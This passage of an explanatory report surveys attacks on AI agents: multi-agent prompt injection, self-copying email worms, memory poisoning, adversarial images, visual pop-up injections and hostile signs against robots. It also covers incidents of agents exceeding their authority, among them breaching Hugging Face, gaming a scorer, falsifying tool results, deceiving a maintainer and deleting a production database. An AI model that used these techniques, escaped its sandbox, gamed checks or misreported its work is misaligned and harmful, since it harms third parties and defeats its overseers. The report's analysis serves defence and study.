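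When a user openly asked GPT-4o to run the same kind of program, it refused 72% of the time and never ran the program. Some attacks succeeded even after a single agent refused. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning people not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code.

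Triedman and colleagues consider this a new kind of attack, distinct from prompt injection, because three older injection texts succeeded in at most 1% of runs. It is still prompt injection by this report's definition, but better disguised. Their baselines were harmless tasks, direct requests and those older texts. They didn't include a single agent with all the tools receiving the same fake error, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the weakness comes from using multiple agents.

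### Injections that copy themselves

An injection can also instruct the model to copy it into whatever the model writes next, which may carry it to other people's agents. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built such an attack and called it Morris II, after a computer worm from 1988. It targets email assistants that search old messages for context when they draft new ones:

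1. The attacker emails a user, whose assistant automatically stores the message.
2. The user later asks for a draft, and the assistant retrieves the hostile message along with others that seem relevant.
3. The model copies the hostile text into the draft and adds private details from the other emails.
4. The user sends the draft, and the recipient's assistant stores it.

The private details go to the user's correspondents rather than to the attacker, so the attack embarrasses people more than it informs anyone.

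The researchers tested Morris II on an assistant they had written, using emails from 20 employees of the former energy company Enron. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails for each draft, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time for replies and for drafts that the user had started. But each mailbox held only 101 emails, so picking 20 at random would also have retrieved the hostile one about 20% of the time. In a mailbox with thousands of emails, the attack would depend much more on how well its wording matched the subject of the draft. Once the assistant had retrieved the message, more than 90% of attempts to copy it succeeded, up to the eleventh assistant in a chain.

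*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as proof of feasibility, not as a worm seen on public email systems. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) found that the attack also worked on Falcon3, a newer open model.

Later work removed some of the attack's limitations. Agents often summarise messages before passing them on, which can destroy an instruction to copy text word for word. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) used one model to write hostile texts, a second to paraphrase them and a third to judge whether the result would still work. The attack targeted files that agents reread on a schedule, so it could restart without a new message. In controlled tests, it spread over three hops between different agent frameworks. Zha and Wang published few success rates and withheld the frameworks' names while reporting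 the flaws to the developers.

These attacks use text that gets agents to act with permissions they already have. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of attack, in which a program breaks into computers, using a language model to plan each break-in, and then copies itself. The program's developers ran it only in a closed virtual network.

### When an attack keeps growing

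Suppose each compromised agent messages k others, and each message succeeds with probability p. Each compromised agent then compromises kp others on average, so the expected number of newly compromised agents in round n is (kp)ⁿ. The attack tends to grow if kp is greater than 1 and dies out if kp is less than 1.

With k = 5 and p = 0.3, kp is 1.5. The tenth round adds about 58 compromised agents on average, for a total of about 171. With p = 0.1, kp is 0.5, and the whole outbreak averages two agents, including the first. Even when kp is 1.5, the attack dies out in about 32% of cases, including the 17% (0.7⁵) in which all five of the first agent's messages fail.

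The model assumes an endless supply of uncompromised agents. In a finite group, agents soon message others that are already compromised, and the spread slows. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, observed this in simulated towns where 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs. The hostile text spread almost exponentially at first, then levelled off, and reached all 50 agents in the largest town after about 11 turns. It spread this way only when it manipulated the importance scores that the agents used to choose which memories to recall. Otherwise, it soon disappeared.

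The model also treats every message as an independent trial with the same chance of success, although copies of one language model tend to react to a text in the same way. It doesn't account for recovery either, which matters because an agent that stays compromised for longer can message more agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines k as the expected number of handovers before someone resets the agent or it corrects itself.

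The projected growth ratio of an attack can depend heavily on the assumed recovery rate. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects a ratio of 21 to 32, where anything above 1 means that the attack persists. It assumes five contacts per round and that operators clear 5% of infections per round, so an infection lasts 20 rounds on average. The ratio is a kp of only 1.05 to 1.6 per round multiplied by those 20 rounds. If operators cleared half of the infections each round, the ratio would be 2.1 to 3.2. These figures are projections from test results, and nobody has observed an outbreak on that scale.

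### Memory poisoning

Many assistants save facts and preferences at the end of a session and add the relevant ones to the context of later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, writes what the agent recalls in session t as

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's request, Mₜ₋₁ is the memory at the end of the previous session, and ρ is the software that selects entries. Memory poisoning plants a false entry in M. The agent only has to read the attacker's text once, and the original page may be gone by the time the entry does harm.

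ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which a travel assistant uses a separate browser tool to visit a page that looks like an advisory on emergency bookings. The tool extracts all the text on the page, including text hidden from human readers, and passes it to the model without marking which parts were hidden. The assistant saves the hidden text as a useful fact. When the user later asks for travel advice, the assistant recommends the attacker's fake booking company. The article gives no success rate, but each step uses an ordinary function of such assistants.

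An attacker has to get a hostile entry saved to memory, then retrieved, then acted on. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that text from outside sources made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about the user. Cohen and colleagues tested retrieval by varying the opening paragraph of a hostile email stored in the Morris II assistant's mailbox. The assistant retrieved the email 77.1% of the time when the opening was about Enron and 19.5% of the time when it was a generic greeting. It retrieved 70% of the mailbox in this test, so the Enron opening did only slightly better than chance and the greeting did much worse. An attacker who knows what the victim writes about therefore has a large advantage.

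Some published attacks would not work on a real product. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack because it required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

### Defences between agents and in memory

Cryptographically signing each message prevents outsiders from impersonating an agent or altering what it sends. It doesn't help when the mail agent signs its own report that the account ends in 884. Signatures can do more if they certify that the content has been checked. *EVOMAL* (2026) models coding agents that save reusable skills to a shared library, where a hostile skill can get copied into new ones. In the model, the spread ends if a gate quarantines new skills that lack a valid signature. In practice, this depends on the signer recognising hostile skills.

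Provenance labels preserve the origin of text as it passes between agents. Lee and Tiwari added a marker to each agent's output so that the next agent could distinguish it from the user's words. The marker alone didn't stop the spread, but it worked well with other defences. A model can ignore such a marker, so a stronger design has ordinary software track the labels, as CaMeL does, and give any summary of an attachment the same label as the attachment. Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*, still list cryptographic tracking of provenance as future research.

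Zha and Wang use labels to break a sequence in which an agent saves untrusted text, a model later reads it, and the model then takes a high-risk action. Their system blocks the later read, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory and restricts what an agent can do after it reads outside material. They prove that no worm can persist through files if the software enforces these rules. As with CaMeL, a false account number could still get through.

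Forcepoint proposes scoring each memory entry for risk before the agent saves it. The software can then reject the entry, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning, so they don't fully replace this review. It also found that agents handle long tasks better when they save and recall more, but that this gives attackers more opportunities.

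Isolation reduces k. In the earlier example with p = 0.3, cutting an agent's contacts from five to three lowers kp from 1.5 to 0.9. But agents may have more contacts than their operators think. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In one, two supposedly separate containers shared a default network, and the researchers could read a file in one container from the other. Turning off the receiving container's network closed this route. Agents that work together need some contact, so isolating them means giving them fewer and narrower channels.

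### Why testing each agent separately isn't enough

A group of agents can have a combination of abilities that no single agent has. In one of Lee and Tiwari's attacks, a document reader read the hostile text, a database agent added personal data to it, and a coding agent wrote the program that sent the data out. A reviewer who checked each agent's tools separately would not have found the lethal trifecta in any of them.

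Agents may also be more likely to take a harmful step when it seems to be part of work already under way. Wu and colleagues tested four models on 20 tasks each. The models took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of cases when given the ordinary version of a task. When the researchers gave them a record of unfinished work in which the prohibited action came next and told them to continue, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. That was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the same models were asked for the harmful action directly. Each model had only one attempt per task, and a modified model had written the records, so real handovers may be less persuasive. The experiment also covered only one handover and didn't show an attack spreading by itself. Still, a developer who tested these models only with ordinary tasks and direct requests for harmful actions would have underestimated the risk.

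A test of the whole group would place hostile text where the group receives outside input and record what every agent does, including after a restart with the same memory. Testers would also have to repeat it when someone adds an agent or a tool, because the addition may provide an ability the attack previously lacked.

### Laboratory results and attacks in use

All the spreading attacks described here come from laboratories. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists 21 incidents, including two later cases that involve self-replication, AgentHopper and ZombieAgent. The list also includes Morris II, which its creators never released, so criminals have not necessarily used every attack on it.

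Memory poisoning shows slightly more signs of real use than worms do. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* cites a report titled *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, which suggests that some businesses may already be trying it. Planting a recommendation in an agent's memory is also a more obvious way to make money than starting a worm.

The research provides little evidence of how often such attacks occur. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 papers on attacks for every one on defences. It rated the papers on four aspects of quality, and real-world applicability scored lowest, at 2.9 out of 5.

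## Systems that see, read and act

Many agents now take in images as well as text. A browser agent may receive a screenshot after every click, and a robot may receive a camera frame before every movement. Both can use a vision-language model, in which a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers like those that represent text tokens. The language model processes image and text together, then outputs a plan, a click or a tool call.

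An agent that sees, reads and acts has the weaknesses of a perception model, a chatbot and a tool-using agent, and an attacker may need to exploit only one of those weaknesses. Shahriar and colleagues found that about half of the attacks in their survey are specific to agents. About two in five carry over from the underlying model, either unchanged or made worse by the agent's tools and memory.

Limits set outside the model are also harder to enforce when an agent works through a screen. Ordinary software can check the arguments of a typed tool call, as Zhu and Cai point out, but a click gives only a position on the screen. The software has to work out what the clicked button does before a rule about payees can block a false payment.

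### Three attacks through one image

If the invoice assistant reads a scan of the invoice, an attacker could alter the pixels so that the model reads the account ending in 310 as one ending in 810. The altered scan is an adversarial example, and a person would probably not notice a small enough change. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes similar attacks on web agents. Some alter only a picture or an advertisement on the page, yet make the agent choose the attacker's content.

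In a robot, such an error can grow because a wrong movement changes the camera's next image, which can lead to another wrong movement. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* therefore describes the size of the pixel change as a poor measure of the risk. It also covers FreezeVLA, an attack that alters the image to make a robot stop acting.

An altered image can also weaken refusals. The gradient is more useful here than in the search for a jailbreak suffix, because pixels can change by small amounts. If I is a picture, x a harmful request and y\* a compliant opening, the attacker can look for a small change d to the picture:

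minimise −log p(y\* | x, I + d) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e

An attacker can also search for an adversarial image that jailbreaks a model. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Qi and colleagues in which a single image made models comply with a wide range of requests for toxic content. If the bound e is small, the image would look ordinary to a person, but the attacker here is usually the user, who needs to hide the change only from a moderator.

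A simpler image jailbreak needs no gradient, because the user just puts the forbidden request into an image as readable text. This fits the mismatched generalisation explanation, since safety training may have covered such requests only as typed text. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which text inside images raised the success rate from 5% to 77% on models with safety training.

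In visual prompt injection, the model reads text in an image correctly and then follows it as an instruction. The attacker could write the note about new bank details on the scanned invoice. Training the vision encoder to resist perturbations would not help, because the model hasn't misread anything.

A person looking at the image could usually read the text too, but not always. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues cite instructions in text too faint for people to notice in a screenshot, which Perplexity's Comet browser still processed. They also cite instructions that appear in an image only after software shrinks it for the model, so a person who checks the original doesn't see them.

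### Pop-ups that adapt to the defence

Earlier tests of visual prompt injection often used pop-ups that openly stated the malicious task. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, published in November 2026, uses pop-ups that look like ordinary requests to sign in, prove that the visitor is human or allow notifications. The button in the pop-up leads to a page or file that the attacker controls, and the address of that page or file is in the code but not in the screenshot. A person would notice the pop-up but might also click on it, as people do with phishing pages.

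The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three goals into 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. One agent sees only screenshots and chooses where to click. The other, a browser agent, also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. The attack succeeds if the agent requests the file, types anything into the fake sign-in page or grants the requested permission before the defence intervenes.

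The attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its parameters. A language model then searches for a pop-up that works against this defence:

1. It tries the standard pop-up against the defended agent.
2. It receives the result and feedback, such as the detector's explanation for an alarm.
3. It rewrites the title, text or button label, or chooses a different background. The goal and the button's destination stay the same.
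4. It repeats this until an attack succeeds or it has used ten rounds, including the first.

The researchers then tested the selected page in three new runs. They compared detectors that look for suspicious content, a guard that checks each action against the user's task, and additions to the agent's prompt. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded against some of these defences.

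| Defence | Browser agent, standard pop-ups | Browser agent, adapted pop-ups | Screenshot agent, standard pop-ups | Screenshot agent, adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | Not tested | 92.0% | Not tested |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, which checks image statistics and wording | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks actions | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
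| A warning in the prompt | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Averaged over all the defences, the adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both agents. This average is weak evidence of how much adapting helped, because the standard pop-ups already succeeded about as often against undefended agents, and most of the defences had barely reduced that rate. The few defences that reduced it more, above all SnapGuard, provide better evidence. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check of image complexity, which plain borders in the browser agent's screenshots had triggered. An attacker who knows about this check can choose a busier background.

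DeAction also raised alarms on harmless pages, in 43 of 60 runs with the browser agent but only 5 of 60 with the screenshot agent. The researchers then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, which reduced the attack success rate to zero. But the retrained detector flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for the browser agent and 38.9% for the screenshot agent, up from 1.1% for both, so it may have learned to recognise pop-ups more than attacks. The zero success rate also appears to apply only to the standard pop-ups, so it doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who adapts.

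WARD-2B blocked every pop-up in an older test, where the pop-ups contained openly malicious instructions. The new pop-ups, like the false account number, contain little that a detector of hostile instructions could find. A fixed rule could instead compare the button's destination with a list of approved sites, but none of the tested defences worked that way.

The main tests used a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Pages that had fooled it also fooled two other open models, of 12 and 30 billion parameters, in 84% to 95% of runs on average. The results don't show how often these pages would fool the largest commercial models. The ten-round limit may understate the risk, since an attacker allowed more rounds might do better.

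### From RoboPAIR to written signs

Early attacks on robots that use language models came through the user's instructions. RoboPAIR, which Robey and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in 2025, automated the search for jailbreaks that would make such robots act harmfully, in simulation and on real machines. To succeed, a robot jailbreak must overcome the model's refusal and make it produce a plan that serves the attacker and that the robot can carry out. An attack that would have counted as a success against a chatbot can fail on a robot because an object is out of reach.

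A written sign doesn't require access to the robot's instructions. Burbano and colleagues assumed an attacker who can place a sign in view, query the model and learn its system prompt, but who can't see its parameters or touch the vehicle. One language model proposed short phrases and learned from those that failed. A second search chose the phrase and colours together:

maximise over s the number of pictures i for which f(p, g(Iᵢ, s)) = zᵢ

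Here s is the sign's wording and colours, g places the sign in picture Iᵢ, f is the target model with its instructions p, and zᵢ is the output the attacker wants. Searching over many pictures makes the sign work from different views, much as expectation over transformation does for printed patterns.

The researchers tested the signs on GPT-4o and on a small open model, InternVL2.5. The first three rows below use pictures that were not used in the search. The last row uses photographs of a printed sign beside an obstacle, taken by a small robotic vehicle's camera.

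| Task and attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses an unsafe landing roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone takes a civilian car for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving system chooses a wrong action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real vehicle continues towards an obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

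Without a sign, InternVL already gave the attacker's preferred answer a third of the time in the driving task, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. The rates for the real vehicle count the commands that the models gave in response to photographs, and don't count collisions. In a simulator that did fly the drone, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the unsafe one in 92% of runs with a sign.

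Wording mattered most in some tasks, but colour could also matter a lot. In the landing task, GPT-4o followed signs with phrases from the list 25.5% of the time when they were in plain colours, and 72.8% of the time after the search had chosen the phrase and colours together. A sign that people can easily read can therefore owe part of its effect to features they would consider irrelevant.

Several of these signs made false claims instead of giving orders. One said a roof was safe, and another labelled a civilian car as a police car. A model that ignored every command in a picture could still be misled by these claims. In one test, GPT-4o identified that the vehicle might hit something but told it to proceed because it took the sign to mean that moving forward was safe.

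Samarakoon and colleagues tested paper notes without an automated search. They photographed a table with three baskets and asked each model to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables. The tests covered 20 hostile notes, three table layouts and three ways of phrasing the task, with ten trials of each combination. An attack counted as successful if the plan matched what the note was meant to achieve, and no robot arm carried out the plans.

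The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note never produced the wrong plan. Generic labels on the table never worked. Notes that claimed the authority of an operator, the system or a safety rule succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the task was phrased.

More detailed instructions made the robot's planner easier to mislead. When the user stated the full sorting rule, the notes succeeded 41.2% of the time against Gemini, compared with 21.3% when the user only asked the robot to put a fruit in the blue basket. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule worked only when the user had stated one, perhaps because there was then a rule to replace.

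Qwen seems to have overlooked more notes than GPT-4o and Gemini did, and also to have rejected more of those it read. The researchers' figures imply that Qwen mentioned the note in about 24% of trials, compared with 35% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini, and that when it did, it complied only about 21% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 58% for Gemini. The researchers attribute Qwen's resistance to overlooking the notes, but the 21% figure contradicts their claim that it always complied when it mentioned one. They identified mentions by keyword, which is a rough method.

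They also tried three defences against the same notes:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model to check its plan in a separate call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text before the model sees the picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text stopped every attack and did no harm in this task, but a robot that sorts medicines needs to read their labels. Burbano and colleagues raise the harder case of a self-driving car, which sometimes has to obey a sign held by a road worker it has never encountered and can't authenticate. The car can't ignore all written instructions, so it has to judge whether each one is appropriate in the circumstances.

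### Where the research is concentrated

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* classified 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, collected up to 15 August 2026. Each record can count towards several attack surfaces.

| Attack surface | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Action, code and tool interfaces | 29 | 46 |
| Signs and other meaningful objects in the scene | 10 | 5 |
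| Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 2 |

Half of the attack records concern perception and half concern action interfaces, but the two groups overlap. The average attack record has about 2.6 labels across all twelve surfaces, and many attacks that alter an image to change a robot's movements have both of these labels. A label also doesn't always show how the attacker gains access. RoboPAIR has the action-interface label although its attacker only writes instructions, and *CHAI* has the perception label although the model reads its signs correctly.

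Researchers have worked mostly on defending the action interface, which three quarters of the defence records cover. A check there can stop a dangerous movement whatever caused it, but it may miss a false memory that leads to a series of harmless-looking movements.

The counts don't show which attacks are most common or most dangerous, and the survey warns against reading them that way. It suggests that researchers study visual and action attacks partly because they are easier to measure. The low count for memory also reflects the survey's scope. Researchers have studied memory poisoning more in software agents. Those attacks may also work on robots that store and retrieve text in the same way, but two records are too few to tell.

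## Agents that exceed their authority with no attacker

An agent can take an unauthorised step to finish the task it was given, and so cause harm that nobody wanted. In the attacks described so far, an attacker wanted the misread sign, the forbidden answer or the €4,200.

Suppose the bank's log shows that the invoice assistant logged in as the finance director and raised the company's payment limit. A dishonest clerk may have told it to, or it may have followed instructions hidden in an attachment. Or it may have found the director's password in a shared folder and used it so that it could pay a supplier's invoice that was above the limit. The log would look the same in all three cases.

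The last case can be an "SI control incident" under the October definition in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). To qualify, the step must be significant and must compromise limits that the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, on the task or for human oversight. According to National Law Review, the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system is the target.

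### Evidence that separates the three cases

| Case | Who called for the harmful step | What the agent's full record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | A request for the harm, or for something that clearly requires it, in the user's messages |
| Hijacking | An outsider | Outside text that calls for the step and entered the context before the agent took it |
| Overstepping | Nobody | No such request or text, and a step that helps with the assigned task |

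The victim usually has no access to this record. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model powered it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events. It had also contacted law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not find evidence that the agents were its own until 20 July.

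Activity logs are also weak evidence of motive. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models may not have considered it cheating to search for answers, but the agents' transcripts, which investigators studied later, contained open discussion of how to cheat.

Transcripts often include a chain of thought, which is text the model writes before it acts. The chain of thought is the best available evidence of why an agent took a step, though the model may leave things out. Agents can also tamper with the rest of the transcript. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, found falsified tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, all of them apparently small tests. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both statements may be true, because a log can accurately record a result that the agent has already falsified.

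An investigator who suspects hijacking could rerun the task without the outside text. But AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* mentions, so the investigator would have to compare many runs with and without the text.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must develop a working exploit for a given software vulnerability. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were supposed to work in sandboxes, isolated from each other and the public internet, and install software packages through an internal service. Instead, about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack that broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model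 that OpenAI never intended to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. The test's 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that had longer to reason were also more likely to join the board. Training had encouraged similar behaviour by rewarding some agents for finding a way through the surrounding infrastructure when they couldn't complete a task with the intended tools. This kind of probing increased over one of the research model's training runs.

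METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to copy. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked another company to get around this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented.

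More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Such an assignment affects the agent that reads it much as a prompt injection would, although no outsider wrote it. This complicates the distinction between hijacking and overstepping, because the group as a whole overstepped while many of its members were following another agent's instructions.

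### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where to look.

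The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company whose test environment Anthropic was using. Country News reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular also gave OpenAI's agents internet access in a separate incident.

Anthropic concludes that the models mostly took real systems for part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. But the three models behaved differently when there were signs that the targets were real:

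- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.
- An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic's explanation fits Opus 4.7 least well. The company says the model continued because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but it describes this reasoning in only two of the four runs.

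### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked agents to solve challenges in simulated computer networks, in 122 runs across seven models. It gave them internet access so they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, most seriously by trying to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting real-world harm.

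Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The share for Mythos 5 is hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. Some prompts were also misconfigured, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. The misconfigured prompts can't be the whole explanation, because agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

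One agent also tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow, though nobody had told it to attack them. If one of those systems had obeyed, its owner would have found evidence of hijacking.

### What the test conditions leave open

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open by mistake, though the prompt denied it | Open on purpose |
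| Filters against cyber misuse | Off | Off | Off |
| Obstacle to the intended solution | Some tasks were impossible | Some agents couldn't reach the intended target | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
| Did agents recognise that they had left the task's scope? | Yes, according to METR | It varied by model | Uncertain |

The agents in all three tests were instructed to hack something. A model with that task has less reason to avoid a break-in than one paying invoices, so the results don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. When it later repeated the test with the system prompt and harness from its products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold. This result is preliminary, and it is unclear how much of the drop came from the prompt, which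 only contains instructions to behave, and how much from the harness.

METR's investigation had limits too. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR couldn't query the main model, and it left much of the reading to AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, because there was so much material. The investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training, although METR had argued in July that investigations should cover this, as The Decoder reports.

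IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how an agent at PocketOS, a software company, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task in May and deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that agents can overstep even when their task doesn't involve hacking.

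### Access that nobody granted

An agent's permissions determine what it can do, and its instructions specify what it should do. Let S be the set of actions the operator intends, G the set the agent's permissions allow, and R the set it can actually carry out. The aim of least privilege is to shrink G until it matches S.

At PocketOS, deleting the database was in G but not in S, and a narrower permission would have prevented it. The Hugging Face attack was in R but not in G. The agents used login credentials that the site's users had exposed on the internet, which work for anyone who finds them. Narrowing permissions at each step of a delegation chain doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the permissions agents pass to each other, not the credentials they find.

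An administrator can read G from a system's settings but can't list R, which depends partly on the agent's skill. An unknown software flaw extends R only if the agent can find it. The OpenAI agents found several such flaws, so R grew during the test while the permissions stayed the same.

### How far scope can be written down

AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people online, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Both omissions are easy to correct in a cyber test, where the operator can list the permitted machines and enforce the list with a firewall.

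Ordinary work is harder to describe because, as with least privilege, nobody can list in advance everything a task will need. A list of prohibited actions is never complete either. For example, a company that forbids an agent to use other people's passwords may not think to forbid it from asking the finance director's agent to raise the limit.

The October definition deals with this by including implicit limits, which is sensible because no employer writes down everything an employee must not do. But an operator may recognise an implicit limit only after an agent has crossed it, which makes such limits hard to train or test for. OpenAI had a similar difficulty in training, because users sometimes want an unexpected shortcut.

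AISI now plans to check that its tasks can be solved in the intended way. Nobody can guarantee this for ordinary work, so an agent also needs a legitimate way to report that it can't finish. Zhu and Cai would give an agent more scope only where there is evidence that its authority is bounded, that people can detect and reverse its failures, and that human control works.

### Who is responsible

The developer trains the model, the operator sets up its environment and permissions, and the user assigns the task. OpenAI had all three roles in the Hugging Face incident, so there was little need to divide responsibility. AISI gave other companies' models internet access and used them without their filters, but it hadn't trained them. Anthropic and Irregular shared the set-up work, and Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

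That attitude is reasonable for preventing incidents, but it doesn't settle who pays when one happens. PocketOS could have restricted deletion, and the agent's developer could perhaps have trained it to ask first. Participants in a NIST workshop wanted contracts to specify vendors' responsibilities and their duty to report incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may divide its updated response guidance into one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part would then cover both misuse and agents that overstep their authority, although only misuse involves a user who intended the harm.

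Contracts between these parties don't cover outsiders. Zhu and Cai point out that affected people may not have delegated anything, and need their own ways to receive notice, object and obtain a remedy. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it did not discover them until July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its disclosure had not noticed anything.

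In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argued on 3 December that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. One of its ten practices does call for coordination with affected parties, but all ten are voluntary and written mainly for organisations that train or test agents.

### Containment or judgement

There is a good case that ordinary security would have prevented these incidents. Anthropic and Irregular could have checked whether the machines were online, and AISI could have restricted which sites its agents could contact. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June an alert led staff to an earlier message board, but they advised that the test didn't have to stop. After a related outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the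 flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

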